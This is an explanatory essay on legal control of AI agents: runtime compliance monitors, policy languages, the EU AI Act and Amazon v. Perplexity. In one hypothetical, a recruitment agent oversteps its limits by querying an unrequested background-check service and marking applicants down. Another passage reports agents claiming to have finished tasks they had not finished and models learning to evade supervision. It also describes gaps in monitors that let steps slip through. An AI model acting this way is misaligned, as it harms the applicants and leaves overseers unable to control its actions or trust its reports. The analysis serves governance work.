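A is the agent and its registered details, P is its execution path so far, s is the step it proposes to take next, and Σ is a ledger of facts about all the organization's agents. The result is the probability that the step would break the policy. Ordinary access control is a narrow case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It can forbid an agent to send email, but it cannot make that ban depend on whether the agent has already read confidential files.

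In the bank example, advisory staff must keep deals secret from traders, so the bank tags its files by side. When the advisory agent opens a deal file, the software that enforces the policies records this in the ledger. If the agent then tries to hand a task to the trading agent, the function finds the advisory side in the ledger and the trading side in the proposed step, and returns 1. The software can then block the step or ask a person. Without the ledger, a check of the trading agent's path alone would find no reason to refuse the handoff.

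Other policies give intermediate scores. One scores an external email by the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, so if the agent has read level 3 material on a 4-level scale, the email would score 0.75. An email that only confirmed a meeting would get the same score, because the score doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. This protects against hidden disclosures but would probably block many harmless emails.

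The software combines the scores from all policies into a single probability that at least one of them is broken:

v = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

If 20 policies each return 0.05, v is about 0.64. A company that stops anything above 0.5 would block the action even though no single policy returned more than 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues list this among their open problems. They also let a company set a budget for the expected number of violating tasks, such as 0.1 at any moment. A risk manager may be comfortable with that, but a lawyer would hesitate to sign a document in which the company accepts some unlawful acts in advance, even though every company runs some risk of them.

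Their paper describes software from Kyvvu, where all three work, but reports no experiment and no measurements of how often the software catches violations or blocks lawful work. They acknowledge that the scores are currently severity ratings that nobody has compared with real violation rates.

The ledger also has trouble with parallel agents, even though they are the reason for having it. Kyvvu's ledger updates with a short delay, so when many agents act at once, one may cross a barrier before the ledger shows that another has made the step unlawful. Making every agent wait for the latest update would close this gap but slow them all down. There is another gap when an agent can write programs. It might write a script that reads a database and emails the contents, then run it as a single step, and the software would check only the step as a whole.

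### Where the legal judgement went

C-Trace makes no legal judgement while an agent is running. People have to make those judgements beforehand, when they write the policy and decide what the formulas mean.

The list of legitimate interests is the clearest example. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data without consent when it has a legitimate interest that the person's interests and rights do not override. A lawyer applies this standard by weighing the company's need against the effect on the people concerned. In C-Trace, that weighing happens once for each purpose, and only the result reaches the gate, as an entry on the list.

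The shop in the example put support on the list and left marketing off, but another lawyer might disagree. The preamble to the GDPR accepts that direct marketing may count as a legitimate interest, and separate EU rules on electronic messages let a company email existing customers, such as Alice, about similar products under certain conditions. If the shop's lawyer added "marketing" to the list, C-Trace would let through the email it blocked before, and its log would show no violation.

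Legal choices also went into the formulas. Kahani and colleagues describe them as "one reasonable reading" of the law, and each formula as printed leaves something out:

- The consent formula looks for any earlier consent to the purpose. If Alice opts in on Monday and withdraws on Tuesday, Monday's consent still satisfies it on Wednesday. The formula also does not require that the consent came from the person whose data the agent is using, which matters if one record covers several customers.
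- The data-minimization formula accepts data that any one of a call's purposes needs. If a single call serves both support and marketing, it may carry the order number, which the shop's own policy does not allow for marketing.
- The erasure formula would block a reply that confirms the deletion and repeats Alice's email address. It has no exceptions by default, although the GDPR allows a company to keep data that it needs for a legal obligation, for example. Kahani and colleagues say that companies can add these exceptions.

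These gaps are not hard to fix once someone notices them. The consent formula, for instance, could require that the latest entry for the same person and purpose be a consent. But a test that uses the same formula to define a violation will not reveal the gap.

The erasure rule also requires the gate to keep some trace of Alice's email address after she has asked the shop to forget her, because the gate has to recognize the address in later messages. Kaptein and colleagues raise the wider problem that a log of an agent's actions contains the sensitive data it was meant to protect. They suggest restricting who can read the details and limiting how long the company keeps them.

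As an outside check, Kahani and colleagues gave a language model the text of the GDPR articles and had it judge 251 of the violations without seeing their formulas. It agreed with the test's verdicts in 88% of cases, with 100% agreement on erasure, 99% on data minimization, 91% on purpose limitation and 71% on consent. The judge was GPT-4o mini, the same small model that ran the agents, and no lawyer labeled the cases, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the model or the test was right when they disagreed.

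The researchers attribute the disagreement on consent to a real ambiguity about when a company needs consent to reuse a support channel. The shop's tool for customer notices is meant for support. If the agent adds a discount code to a notice about Alice's refund, the notice has arguably become marketing. C-Trace would probably allow the notice, because it adds a purpose to a tool's usual one only when the customer's request names that purpose.

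C-Trace does not cover companies' GDPR duties to assess the impact of high-risk uses of data before starting them, keep records of how they use data, and report breaches. Kahani and colleagues leave these out because the duties fall on the organization as a whole, and a monitor inside one conversation cannot check them.

### Who writes the rules

Several researchers have proposed ways to divide this work between lawyers and engineers. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes that compliance staff write a machine-readable file that stays with the agent and lists what it may do, must not do and must escalate. Engineers then make the agent conform to the file without having to interpret the law. Any change to the file creates a new version that needs new approval, and every exception must list an approver and an expiry date. The paper contains worked examples but no measurements.

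Mavračić prints three example rules for an agent that makes British bank payments. The agent may pay up to £2,000 to a payee the customer has paid before, if the identity and fraud checks are clean. It must escalate a payment of £1,000 or more to a new payee, as well as anything with a high risk score. It must refuse if the customer has failed identity checks or the payee is under sanctions. None of these rules covers a clean payment of £500 to a new payee, or one of £2,500 to a familiar payee. The full file may cover them elsewhere. If it does not, the result depends on what the software does when no rule applies, and an engineer might make that decision without noticing that it has legal consequences.

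In *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026), people also interpret the law. Compliance engineers write and approve each obligation in a structured form, and a program turns it into a check the same way every time. Across 24 test runs, median check times ranged from about 15 to 62 milliseconds, much slower than C-Trace but fast enough for most agents. In one run, the same record of an AI decision passed the rules for the United States and China but failed those for the EU because it lacked an explanation. A company that operates in all three places could use the same agent in each and change the rules.

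### Rego, Cedar and rules written as prompts

Companies that write such rules often use an existing policy language. Rego, the language of the widely used free program Open Policy Agent, takes a structured document, such as a description of a proposed action, and returns a decision. It can express almost any condition, but it doesn't keep a record of earlier actions, so the company has to include the agent's history in the document. Kahani and colleagues did this for the Rego version of their policy. Cedar, another policy language, is narrower. It covers who may do what to which resource, and its designers restricted it so that software can check policies for errors.

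*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) compares equivalent rules written in Rego and Cedar on 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian law. Two people with experience in relevant fields, such as data protection or public administration, had independently marked each action as allow, refuse or review, and they agreed on every case. The rules in each language matched the human answers in 80% of cases and wrongly allowed nothing. In the other 30 cases, they sent for review actions that both people would have allowed.

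Those 30 were more than a third of the 80 actions that the people allowed. The cause was that the researchers had written the rules too cautiously, so switching languages would not have helped. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that too many needless reviews can cause approval fatigue or lead teams to bypass the gate.

A language model, Gemma 4 31B, did better on the same cases, matching the people in 97% of them and also wrongly allowing nothing. It took 1.34 seconds per decision, against 1.89 milliseconds for Rego and 8.56 milliseconds for Cedar, although the three did not run under comparable conditions. The sample contained only 70 actions that the people would have refused or reviewed, so the true rate of wrongly allowing such actions could still be as high as about 4%. The two people also agreed on every case, which suggests that the cases were clearer than those that reach a legal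 department.

Rules can also be written as prompts for a language model that judges each action. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, had a model read a company's design documents, extract the security rules and turn them into prompts for a second model. Security engineers reviewed the prompts before use. Prompts can handle vague wording that Rego cannot, but the results were weak. The best model found 53% of the rules that engineers had identified for a human-resources application, and 19% for a security application. With the finished prompts, GPT-4o judged 68% to 73% of inputs and outputs correctly.

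Kholkar and Ahuja report that the engineers approved the prompts after minimal changes. That is hard to reconcile with a method that missed about half of the rules or more. Perhaps reviewers given a list of rules check the ones on it and rarely think of the missing ones.

### Translating the law with a language model

A team in Britain wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986, and several programming languages for legal rules have appeared since. Translating statutes by hand is slow, and researchers now want language models to write the first draft. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes an attempt with Article 6 of the GDPR, which lists the lawful grounds for using personal data. A single prompt turns the text into if-then rules and a logic program, which legal experts then check and correct. The finished program can output a readable explanation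 of each decision.

The difficulty is finding the model's mistakes. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes loud errors from silent ones. In one attempt, the model called a nonexistent function to check whether a license was valid, so the program would not run and the mistake was easy to find. In three other translations, the code ran and looked plausible but was wrong, and the researchers discovered the errors only while preparing the paper. The model also left out time unless they specifically asked for it, although legal rules nearly always apply to some period.

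Models may make fewer silent errors as they improve, but a company would still have to find the ones that remain. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which tests another method of turning policies into rules, warns that ambiguous wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules and that time limits may not fit its rule format. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) has a model repeatedly check and revise its own code. Its reported accuracy gains include 1.3 and 1.4 percentage points in tests that covered federal tax law. A lawyer would still need to check the code after improvements of that size.

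The main problem may be abstraction rather than logic, meaning the choice of which facts and distinctions a rule should represent. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites work by Nguyen and colleagues, who used language models to write GDPR rules and found that most failures came from such choices. C-Trace's consent formula has the same type of error, although people wrote it. Its logic is valid, but it doesn't represent the fact that a person can withdraw consent.

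A lawyer who cannot read code can still catch such errors by describing situations and stating the right answer for each. For the consent rule, she might write that Alice opts in on Monday, withdraws on Tuesday, and the agent tries to email her on Wednesday, so the gate must block the email. When an engineer runs the case, the printed formula allows the email, which reveals the error. Lawyers already test proposed rules in much this way, by applying them to facts. The company can also rerun these cases whenever someone changes a rule. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend comparing decisions under the old and new rules before a change takes effect, so that a reviewer can inspect every action the change would newly allow or refuse.

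However, the cases cover only what the lawyer thought of. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running a new rule on real activity for a while without letting it block anything. Lawyers could then read a sample of its decisions, including some where it would have allowed the action, and add the ones it got wrong to the set of cases.

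## The EU AI Act: assessment before release

While C-Trace checks an agent at every step, the European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, requires most review before a system is released. It treats AI much as the EU treats lifts, toys and medical devices, whose makers have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing.

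Those duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So no company has had to take an agent through the procedure, and lawyers have no decided cases to cite.

### What the provider has to do

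The Act assigns most of the work to the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Deployers, the organizations that use the system, have lighter duties. Suppose a software company wants to sell employers an agent that reads job applicants' CVs from a database, ranks them against the job description, schedules interviews and sends rejection emails.

Under Article 9, the company must identify how the agent could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example by ranking women lower than men with the same experience. It must then reduce those risks, test the result, and keep doing so throughout the system's life. Article 12 requires the agent to log events automatically, including any that could reveal a new risk or a change big enough to need a new review. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the agent effectively while it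 runs. Other articles cover accuracy, security and instructions for use.

Before release, the system must pass a conformity assessment against all these requirements. For recruitment software, the provider does the assessment itself. The Act requires an independent body mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed one. The software company then signs a declaration that its agent complies and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys. Like the certificate that Knight Capital's chief executive signed, the declaration is a firm's judgement of its own system, so its reliability depends on how well the firm knows what the system does.

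Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze data on how the agent performs after release. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current customer will use the modified version.

Engineers also need to know how accurate a system must be. A provider that follows the EU's official technical standards is presumed to comply. But the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing on the timetable. For now, a provider has to interpret phrases such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which are standards in the lawyer's sense.

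Kaptein and colleagues match these duties to parts of their framework. Their engine's log would serve Article 12, because it records each step the agent took, what the engine decided about it and which version of the policy applied. Continuous scoring against a risk budget would serve Article 9, and a pause for human approval would serve Article 14. The match is close because they designed the framework with the Act in view. They also warn that an attacker who takes over the engine could make it approve forbidden actions, a risk the Act's drafters probably did not anticipate.

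### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act does not define "AI agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions already cover agents, but describes the Commission's thinking on them as "only preliminary".

An agent's use determines whether it is high-risk. Few duties would apply to the agent that prepares a quarterly report. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, published by the industry foundation AAIF, gives the example of an agent that summarizes documents. Its classification can change if a company connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

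The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents define an agent's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the advertising shows the product sorting job applications. If the final version keeps this rule, companies that sell general office agents will have to choose between a full conformity assessment and a credible ban on uses such as hiring. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

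### A recruitment agent that starts checking backgrounds

The software company assesses its agent with access to the CV database, a calendar and email. It also lets the agent make web requests to confirm that an applicant's former employer exists. Some months after release, a session cannot explain a two-year gap in a CV. It finds an online background-check service, submits the applicant's name and date of birth, and moves her down the ranking because the service returns a fraud conviction. Other sessions occasionally do the same, though nobody at the software company or the employer asked for this.

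Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sets out this test in detail.

A lawyer would check the technical documentation to see whether the company foresaw the change. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that picks from a documented list of tools is behaving as designed, provided that the company foresaw, tested and assessed that behavior. If the documentation named the background-check service and reported tests of it, that would settle the question, but it does not mention the service. The company might point to a sentence saying that the agent "may consult external sources", but that should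 not be enough, because nobody can test a service they have not identified. *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this strict reading. It exempts changes in systems that keep learning after release only if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them.

Using the service very probably affects compliance. The service may confuse the applicant with a stranger of the same name, so the company's accuracy tests no longer show how accurate the rankings are. The recruiter sees a lower rank but cannot know that it rests on a criminal record, possibly someone else's, which weakens the oversight that the company assessed. It is less clear that the intended purpose has changed, because the provider defines that purpose in documents that the agent cannot rewrite.

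Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance, while the recital covers any change that "may affect" it. If every record the service returned had so far been correct, the company would rely on the article's wording and an applicant's lawyer on the recital's. Hacker and Holweg (2026) point out in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that recitals are not strictly binding, but regulators and courts often use them to interpret the articles.

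*Update Opacity* (2026) sorts changes to high-risk systems in a similar way. A new purpose always requires a new assessment, and an unplanned change requires one if it affects compliance. Applied to the recruitment agent, the test gives these results:

| After release | Foreseen? | Effect | New assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses between its documented tools | Yes | None beyond what the company assessed | No |
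| Agent books interviews through a different calendar service | No | Probably none on compliance | Probably not |
| Agent consults a background-check service | No | Accuracy and oversight | Very probably |
| Employer uses the agent to choose staff for dismissal | No | New purpose | Yes |

In the last row, the employer must act because Article 25 passes the provider's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. An employer that connected the background-check service itself would also take on those duties and have to assess an agent it did not build. When the agent finds the service by itself, no person has modified the system. The sensible reading is that the software company remains responsible, since it gave the agent open access to the web. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw or disable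 it. The employer must monitor the agent and, if it sees a risk, stop using the agent and inform the provider and the authorities.

The employer may be the only party with the logs, though, and only the provider may know what the first assessment covered. The Commission plans guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

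Article 46 lets national authorities temporarily authorize a high-risk system while its assessment is under way, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. A hiring tool is unlikely to qualify. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a substantially modified system is legally a new one, so its provider must complete a new assessment and wait for new certification. Recruitment software does not need an outside certificate, so the wait lasts as long as the provider's own testing.

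The company can avoid most of the wait by undoing the change. Within minutes, an engineer could restrict the agent's web requests to a list of approved addresses, and the agent would again do only what the company had assessed. The company could then decide whether background checks are worth assessing properly.

That does not help the applicants already affected. Suppose the employer runs 40 sessions that each rank 50 applicants a day, and the agent consults the service once in 5,000 rankings. After ten working days, it has ranked 20,000 people and marked down about four of them because of a background check. If the logs show which outside services the agent called, someone can find those four and review their applications. If not, the employer cannot fully trust any of the 20,000 rankings.

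### Whether the system changed at all

Article 3(23) requires "a change to an AI system", and the software company could argue that there wasn't one. The model, the instructions and the list of tools are the same as on the day of release.

Arithmetic partly supports the company. If the agent had a one-in-5,000 chance of consulting background-check services in each ranking from the start, a test of 1,000 rankings before release would have had an 82% chance of missing the behavior. The company would have needed to test about 15,000 rankings for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The employer's sessions would probably reveal it within a week. The behavior would then be a risk that the first assessment overlooked. The company would still have to correct it under Article 20, but it would be open to dispute whether the company also needed a new conformity assessment.

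Nannini and colleagues consider this the deepest tension in the current rules. The EU borrowed the idea of substantial modification from product law, where a modification is an event, such as a software update that someone installs on a particular date. An agent's behavior can drift without any such event, for example as it accumulates memories from earlier sessions or finds new ways to combine its tools.

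*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) treats any change to the agent's configuration as a substantial modification. Software can detect such a change by computing a short code from the configuration and comparing it with the original code. Kaptein and colleagues use a similar code at the start of each task to check that nobody has altered the agent's definition. The 2026 paper's rule is clear, but it is both too broad and too narrow for the Act. Correcting a typing error in the instructions would trigger a new assessment, while the background checks would not, because the configuration never changed.

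Nannini and colleagues also propose monitoring the agent's behavior. The provider would save versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, compare its conduct with a baseline from the first assessment, and reassess when the difference passed a threshold. This could catch the background checks if the company tracked which outside addresses the agent contacted. The threshold is the hard part to set because, as *Conformance as a Distribution* observes, the Act does not specify what share of failures is acceptable, how confident a provider must be or how long an assessment remains valid. That paper proposes adding all three, so that a provider would claim, for example, an error rate below a stated level, with a stated confidence, until a stated date.

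The strongest claim in the literature is that high-risk agents cannot satisfy the Act at all if nobody can trace their drift. Nannini and colleagues called this the current legal position in April 2026, before the amending law delayed the duties. Their reading of the requirements is persuasive, because a company that cannot tell when its system has departed from the assessment cannot show that the system still matches it.

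Providers can make drift easier to trace by limiting what an agent can do. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits in the tools, because a model may ignore an instruction in its prompt. If the recruitment agent can reach only approved addresses, its attempt to contact a background-check service fails. Adding the service requires a person to edit the list, a dated change that a lawyer can review in advance. The limit would also block useful actions that nobody had planned, and it would not prevent all background checks, because the agent could still email a former employer to ask why the applicant left.

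### Overseeing forty sessions at once

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, disregard its output and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. The article sets another standard by requiring oversight to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. It does not specify how many sessions one person may oversee.

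The employer's 40 sessions rank 2,000 applicants a day. Spending three minutes on each applicant would take 100 hours a day, the work of 13 recruiters. Kaptein and colleagues write that routing every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. It may not satisfy even the letter, because the article requires people to be able to oversee a system effectively. An employer that gave all 2,000 rankings to two recruiters would struggle to show that they could do so, especially after the Claude Code study, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

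Nannini and colleagues think the Act lets people review some actions afterward, watch others as they happen, and approve in advance only those whose remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. A recruiter could check the recruitment agent's interview bookings afterward, because she can cancel them. Rejection emails are harder to take back, since the applicant may accept another job, so there is a good case for approving them first.

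They also suggest that software should pause only the steps that depend on a pending decision. If a recruiter has not yet approved one applicant's rejection, the agent can keep scheduling everyone else's interviews. This removes much of the delay that often leads companies to cut back on review, although the recruiter still has just as many decisions to make.

An employer could also reduce the recruiter's workload by sending her only close calls. If 5% of applicants fall near the cutoff, she would have 100 cases a day, or five hours of work. Nannini and colleagues recommend this kind of closer oversight for credit scores near a decision threshold. But reviewing only close calls could miss the woman with the fraud conviction, who might have ranked far below the cutoff. The recruiter would therefore also need to see a random sample of clear rejections and every case in which the agent used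 an unusual source.

A human overseer would need to see what the agent did as well as what it reported. A language model may have learned to evade supervision, either from its training text or from training that rewarded it for getting past a checker. Nannini and colleagues cite a test of deployed agents in which some reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They therefore want oversight to rely on controls outside the model. They also cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing.

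Hacker and Holweg would move oversight up a level, to the software that divides a job among agents and coordinates them. A person would supervise the whole operation rather than each decision. This suits an employer with 40 sessions, because a pattern such as a sudden rise in calls to one outside service may be visible only across all of them. It protects a single applicant less well, because their case would be only one of many in the total. For contracts, they also propose a "traffic light" scheme that would require more authorization for riskier tasks, and a list in law of acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

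The Spanish data-protection authority's February 2026 guidance on agents under the GDPR offers a more concrete test. An agent should not combine processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking autonomous action that affects people without human oversight. The recruitment agent does all three. Strangers write the CVs and can hide instructions in them, the database contains personal histories, and the agent sends rejections. To pass, the employer would have to have a person review rejections before they are sent, or remove the agent's access to either untrusted input or sensitive data. A hiring agent would be of little use if it could not read CVs. A lawyer can apply this test to a design in an afternoon, without predicting what the agent will do in any particular run.

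### What applies in the meantime

Parts of the Act already cover the recruitment agent. Since February 2025 it has been illegal, with limited exceptions, to use AI to infer people's emotions at work. Since August 2026, an agent that chats with applicants has had to tell them it is an AI system. The GDPR applies in full and restricts both the use of criminal records and decisions made without human involvement.

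The duties on risk management, logs, oversight and conformity assessment begin in December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* stresses that the amending law left the core requirements unchanged, and Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed whether or not the missing technical standards are ready.

Systems already on the market by then come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A provider that releases its recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it makes no significant design changes. If the agent then began checking backgrounds without being told to, the provider could argue that the design had not changed and that the high-risk rules still did not apply.

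## Amazon v. Perplexity: agents on other companies' websites

The recruitment agent found a background-check service online, but the owner of that service may not want agents there at all. American courts have begun to consider a similar dispute over shopping. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an agent that shops on Amazon through the customer's own account. More than a year later, the courts have ruled only provisionally, and only on one agent's use of one website.

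### How Comet shops

Comet runs on the customer's computer, as Chrome or Safari does. Suppose a customer asks Comet's agent, the Assistant, to find printer paper for under $30. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the Amazon page in the browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back the next instruction. If the customer has logged in, the Assistant can work inside her account and place the order.

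Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that the company's AI products were not allowed in its store, and objected again afterward. In the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that the dispute centers on how the Assistant presents itself. A browser sends each website a short line of text, the user-agent string, which names the software. Perplexity decided not to identify its agent in this string, because doing so would have let Amazon block it.

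Amazon says it warned Perplexity at least five times from November 2024, according to *US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon* (2026). It also says that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after the block. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba, accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) of having "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued four days later.

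Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions. Amazon earns $68.6 billion from advertising, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, and launched its own AI agents in 2025. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the suit an attempt to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertisements.

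### Whose permission counts

Amazon relied on two laws against hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law from 1984, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding the access one is authorized to have. A company that loses at least $5,000 in a year because of a violation can sue. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act makes it a crime to knowingly and without permission access a computer or cause someone else to access it.

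The customer has agreed to let the Assistant use her account, but Amazon has refused to allow it. Amazon argued that its refusal is decisive, and that the visitor is Perplexity because Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant. According to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon said in a December 2025 filing that the agent on Perplexity's system does the sending and receiving, even if it reaches the store through a customer's computer. Perplexity replied that only the customer's browser ever contacts Amazon. It compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a shopper's address at checkout, and said that software has no intent apart from the user's.

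On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a court decides the whole case. It barred Perplexity from the password-protected parts of the store. Chesney had indicated that the decision was a close call, but she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission "but without authorization by Amazon". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls calling her short written order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the statute to agents. Chesney delayed the ban for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the appeals court then put it on hold, so it never took effect.

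The Ninth Circuit appeals court vacated the injunction on 4 August. The federal act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and Judge Smith read that word to mean a person or company, not software. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so he concluded that, on these facts, the customer accesses the store and the Assistant is her tool. That made it irrelevant whether Perplexity had authorization, and he did not decide whose permission counts. He decided the California claim in the same way.

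He gave two more reasons for reading the act narrowly. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favor of the accused. Amazon's reading could also have made customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access, which he thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted.

### Why the earlier decisions did not settle it

The nearest precedent favored Amazon. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' consent, it had promotional messages sent to their Facebook friends, and it continued after Facebook told it by letter to stop. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the federal act in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Chesney applied that decision to an agent for the first time, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*.

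Judge Smith distinguished *Facebook v. Power Ventures* because the court in 2016 had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. Almost all of that court's analysis concerned authorization.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who searched a police database in exchange for money. His login was valid, and the Supreme Court held that misusing it did not violate the act. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down for a given person. Judge Smith also took his definition of access from the decision, which treats it as entering a computer system or part of one. The sergeant ran the search himself, so the justices had no reason to ask who had entered the system. In the Comet case everyone agreed that the customer could pass the gate, and as Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains, the result depended on who went through it.

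*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) involved a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit doubted that the act covers pages anyone can open without a password. That describes Amazon's product pages, but customers' accounts require a password. Judge Smith cited the case mainly for its view that the act is meant to stop people from breaking into computers.

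Perplexity also cited a 2022 district court decision about BrandTotal, whose browser extension recorded what users saw on Facebook as they browsed. The judge declined to extend the act to this tool. Judge Smith noted that the Assistant does more than record pages, since it moves around the store.

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the customer as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. Lawyers have no precedent for choosing between the two sides' analogies, each of which describes part of what Comet does.

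### A year in court

The main steps so far, with the number of days each took:

| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon sues and requests an injunction | 4 November 2025 | – |
| District court grants it | 9 March 2026 | 125 |
| Appeals court hears argument | 11 June | 94 |
| Appeals court vacates the injunction | 4 August | 54 |
| Appeals court refuses to reconsider | 10 September | 37 |
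| Amazon files an amended complaint | 21 September | 11 |
| District court hears Perplexity's request to dismiss it | 20 November | 60 |
| Press reports that part of the suit may proceed | 1 December | 11 |

The whole sequence took 392 days. The first appellate answer took 273, even though the appeals court had ordered an expedited schedule.

Amazon's amended complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about how its system works. Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it had told the judges (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At the November hearing, the district judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). She then dismissed part of the suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and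 iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

Neither side has won the case yet. The August decision is a prediction that Amazon is unlikely to succeed, based on the evidence so far. Judge Smith limited it to this agent, this website and this record, and wrote that it does not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". He left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers, and whether Perplexity could be liable under other law, such as tort. The decision also depends on a fact that would not be true of a version of Comet in which Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly.

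### What the ruling tells other companies

Because that fact was so important, the ruling is hard to apply to other agents. Two shopping agents could look identical to a customer even if one works in a browser on her laptop and the other in a browser on its maker's servers. The second maker's computers would log in to Amazon themselves, so *Power Ventures* would fit much better, and the maker could lose where Perplexity won.

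Suppose the agent preparing a company's quarterly report uses an employee's password to collect competitors' prices from a subscription website. On Judge Smith's reasoning, the company is the user because it runs the agent, and therefore the company accesses the site. A lawyer would then have to consider whether that access was authorized, which Judge Smith did not decide. *Power Ventures* held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the federal act, but that continuing after a direct refusal can. The lawyer would ask whether the site had written to the company to refuse access, and perhaps whether the person who received the letter had told anyone.

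The agent may also have chosen the site itself, perhaps during a scheduled run at night, whereas the Comet customer asked for Amazon. If an employee was asleep and had never heard of the website, it is less natural to say that she accessed it. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit's nine western states do not have to follow the decision.

No precedent covers these situations, and agents can create them quickly. Fifty agents that each logged in to one outside site an hour, eight hours a day on weekdays, would have made 78,000 logins during the 273 days before the appeals court ruled. Most would have been repeat visits, so they would have raised far fewer separate legal questions. A company whose agents use 30 sites has about 30 questions, plus another whenever an agent finds a new site, a site changes its terms or an engineer moves the agent to a different server.

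### More courts or earlier guidance

Several courts could take up such questions at the same time, but that would not shorten any one case, just as hiring more lawyers does not shorten a single review. Ten district courts would each have needed something like Chesney's 125 days, but they might have covered ten situations, including agents on phones, agents on a vendor's servers and agents that a company runs for itself. They might also have disagreed. When appeals courts conflict, only the Supreme Court or Congress can settle the matter nationally, and that is slow. Litigation over one preliminary injunction in *hiQ* lasted from August 2017 until April 2022, partly because the Supreme Court sent the case back for the Ninth Circuit to reconsider after *Van Buren*.

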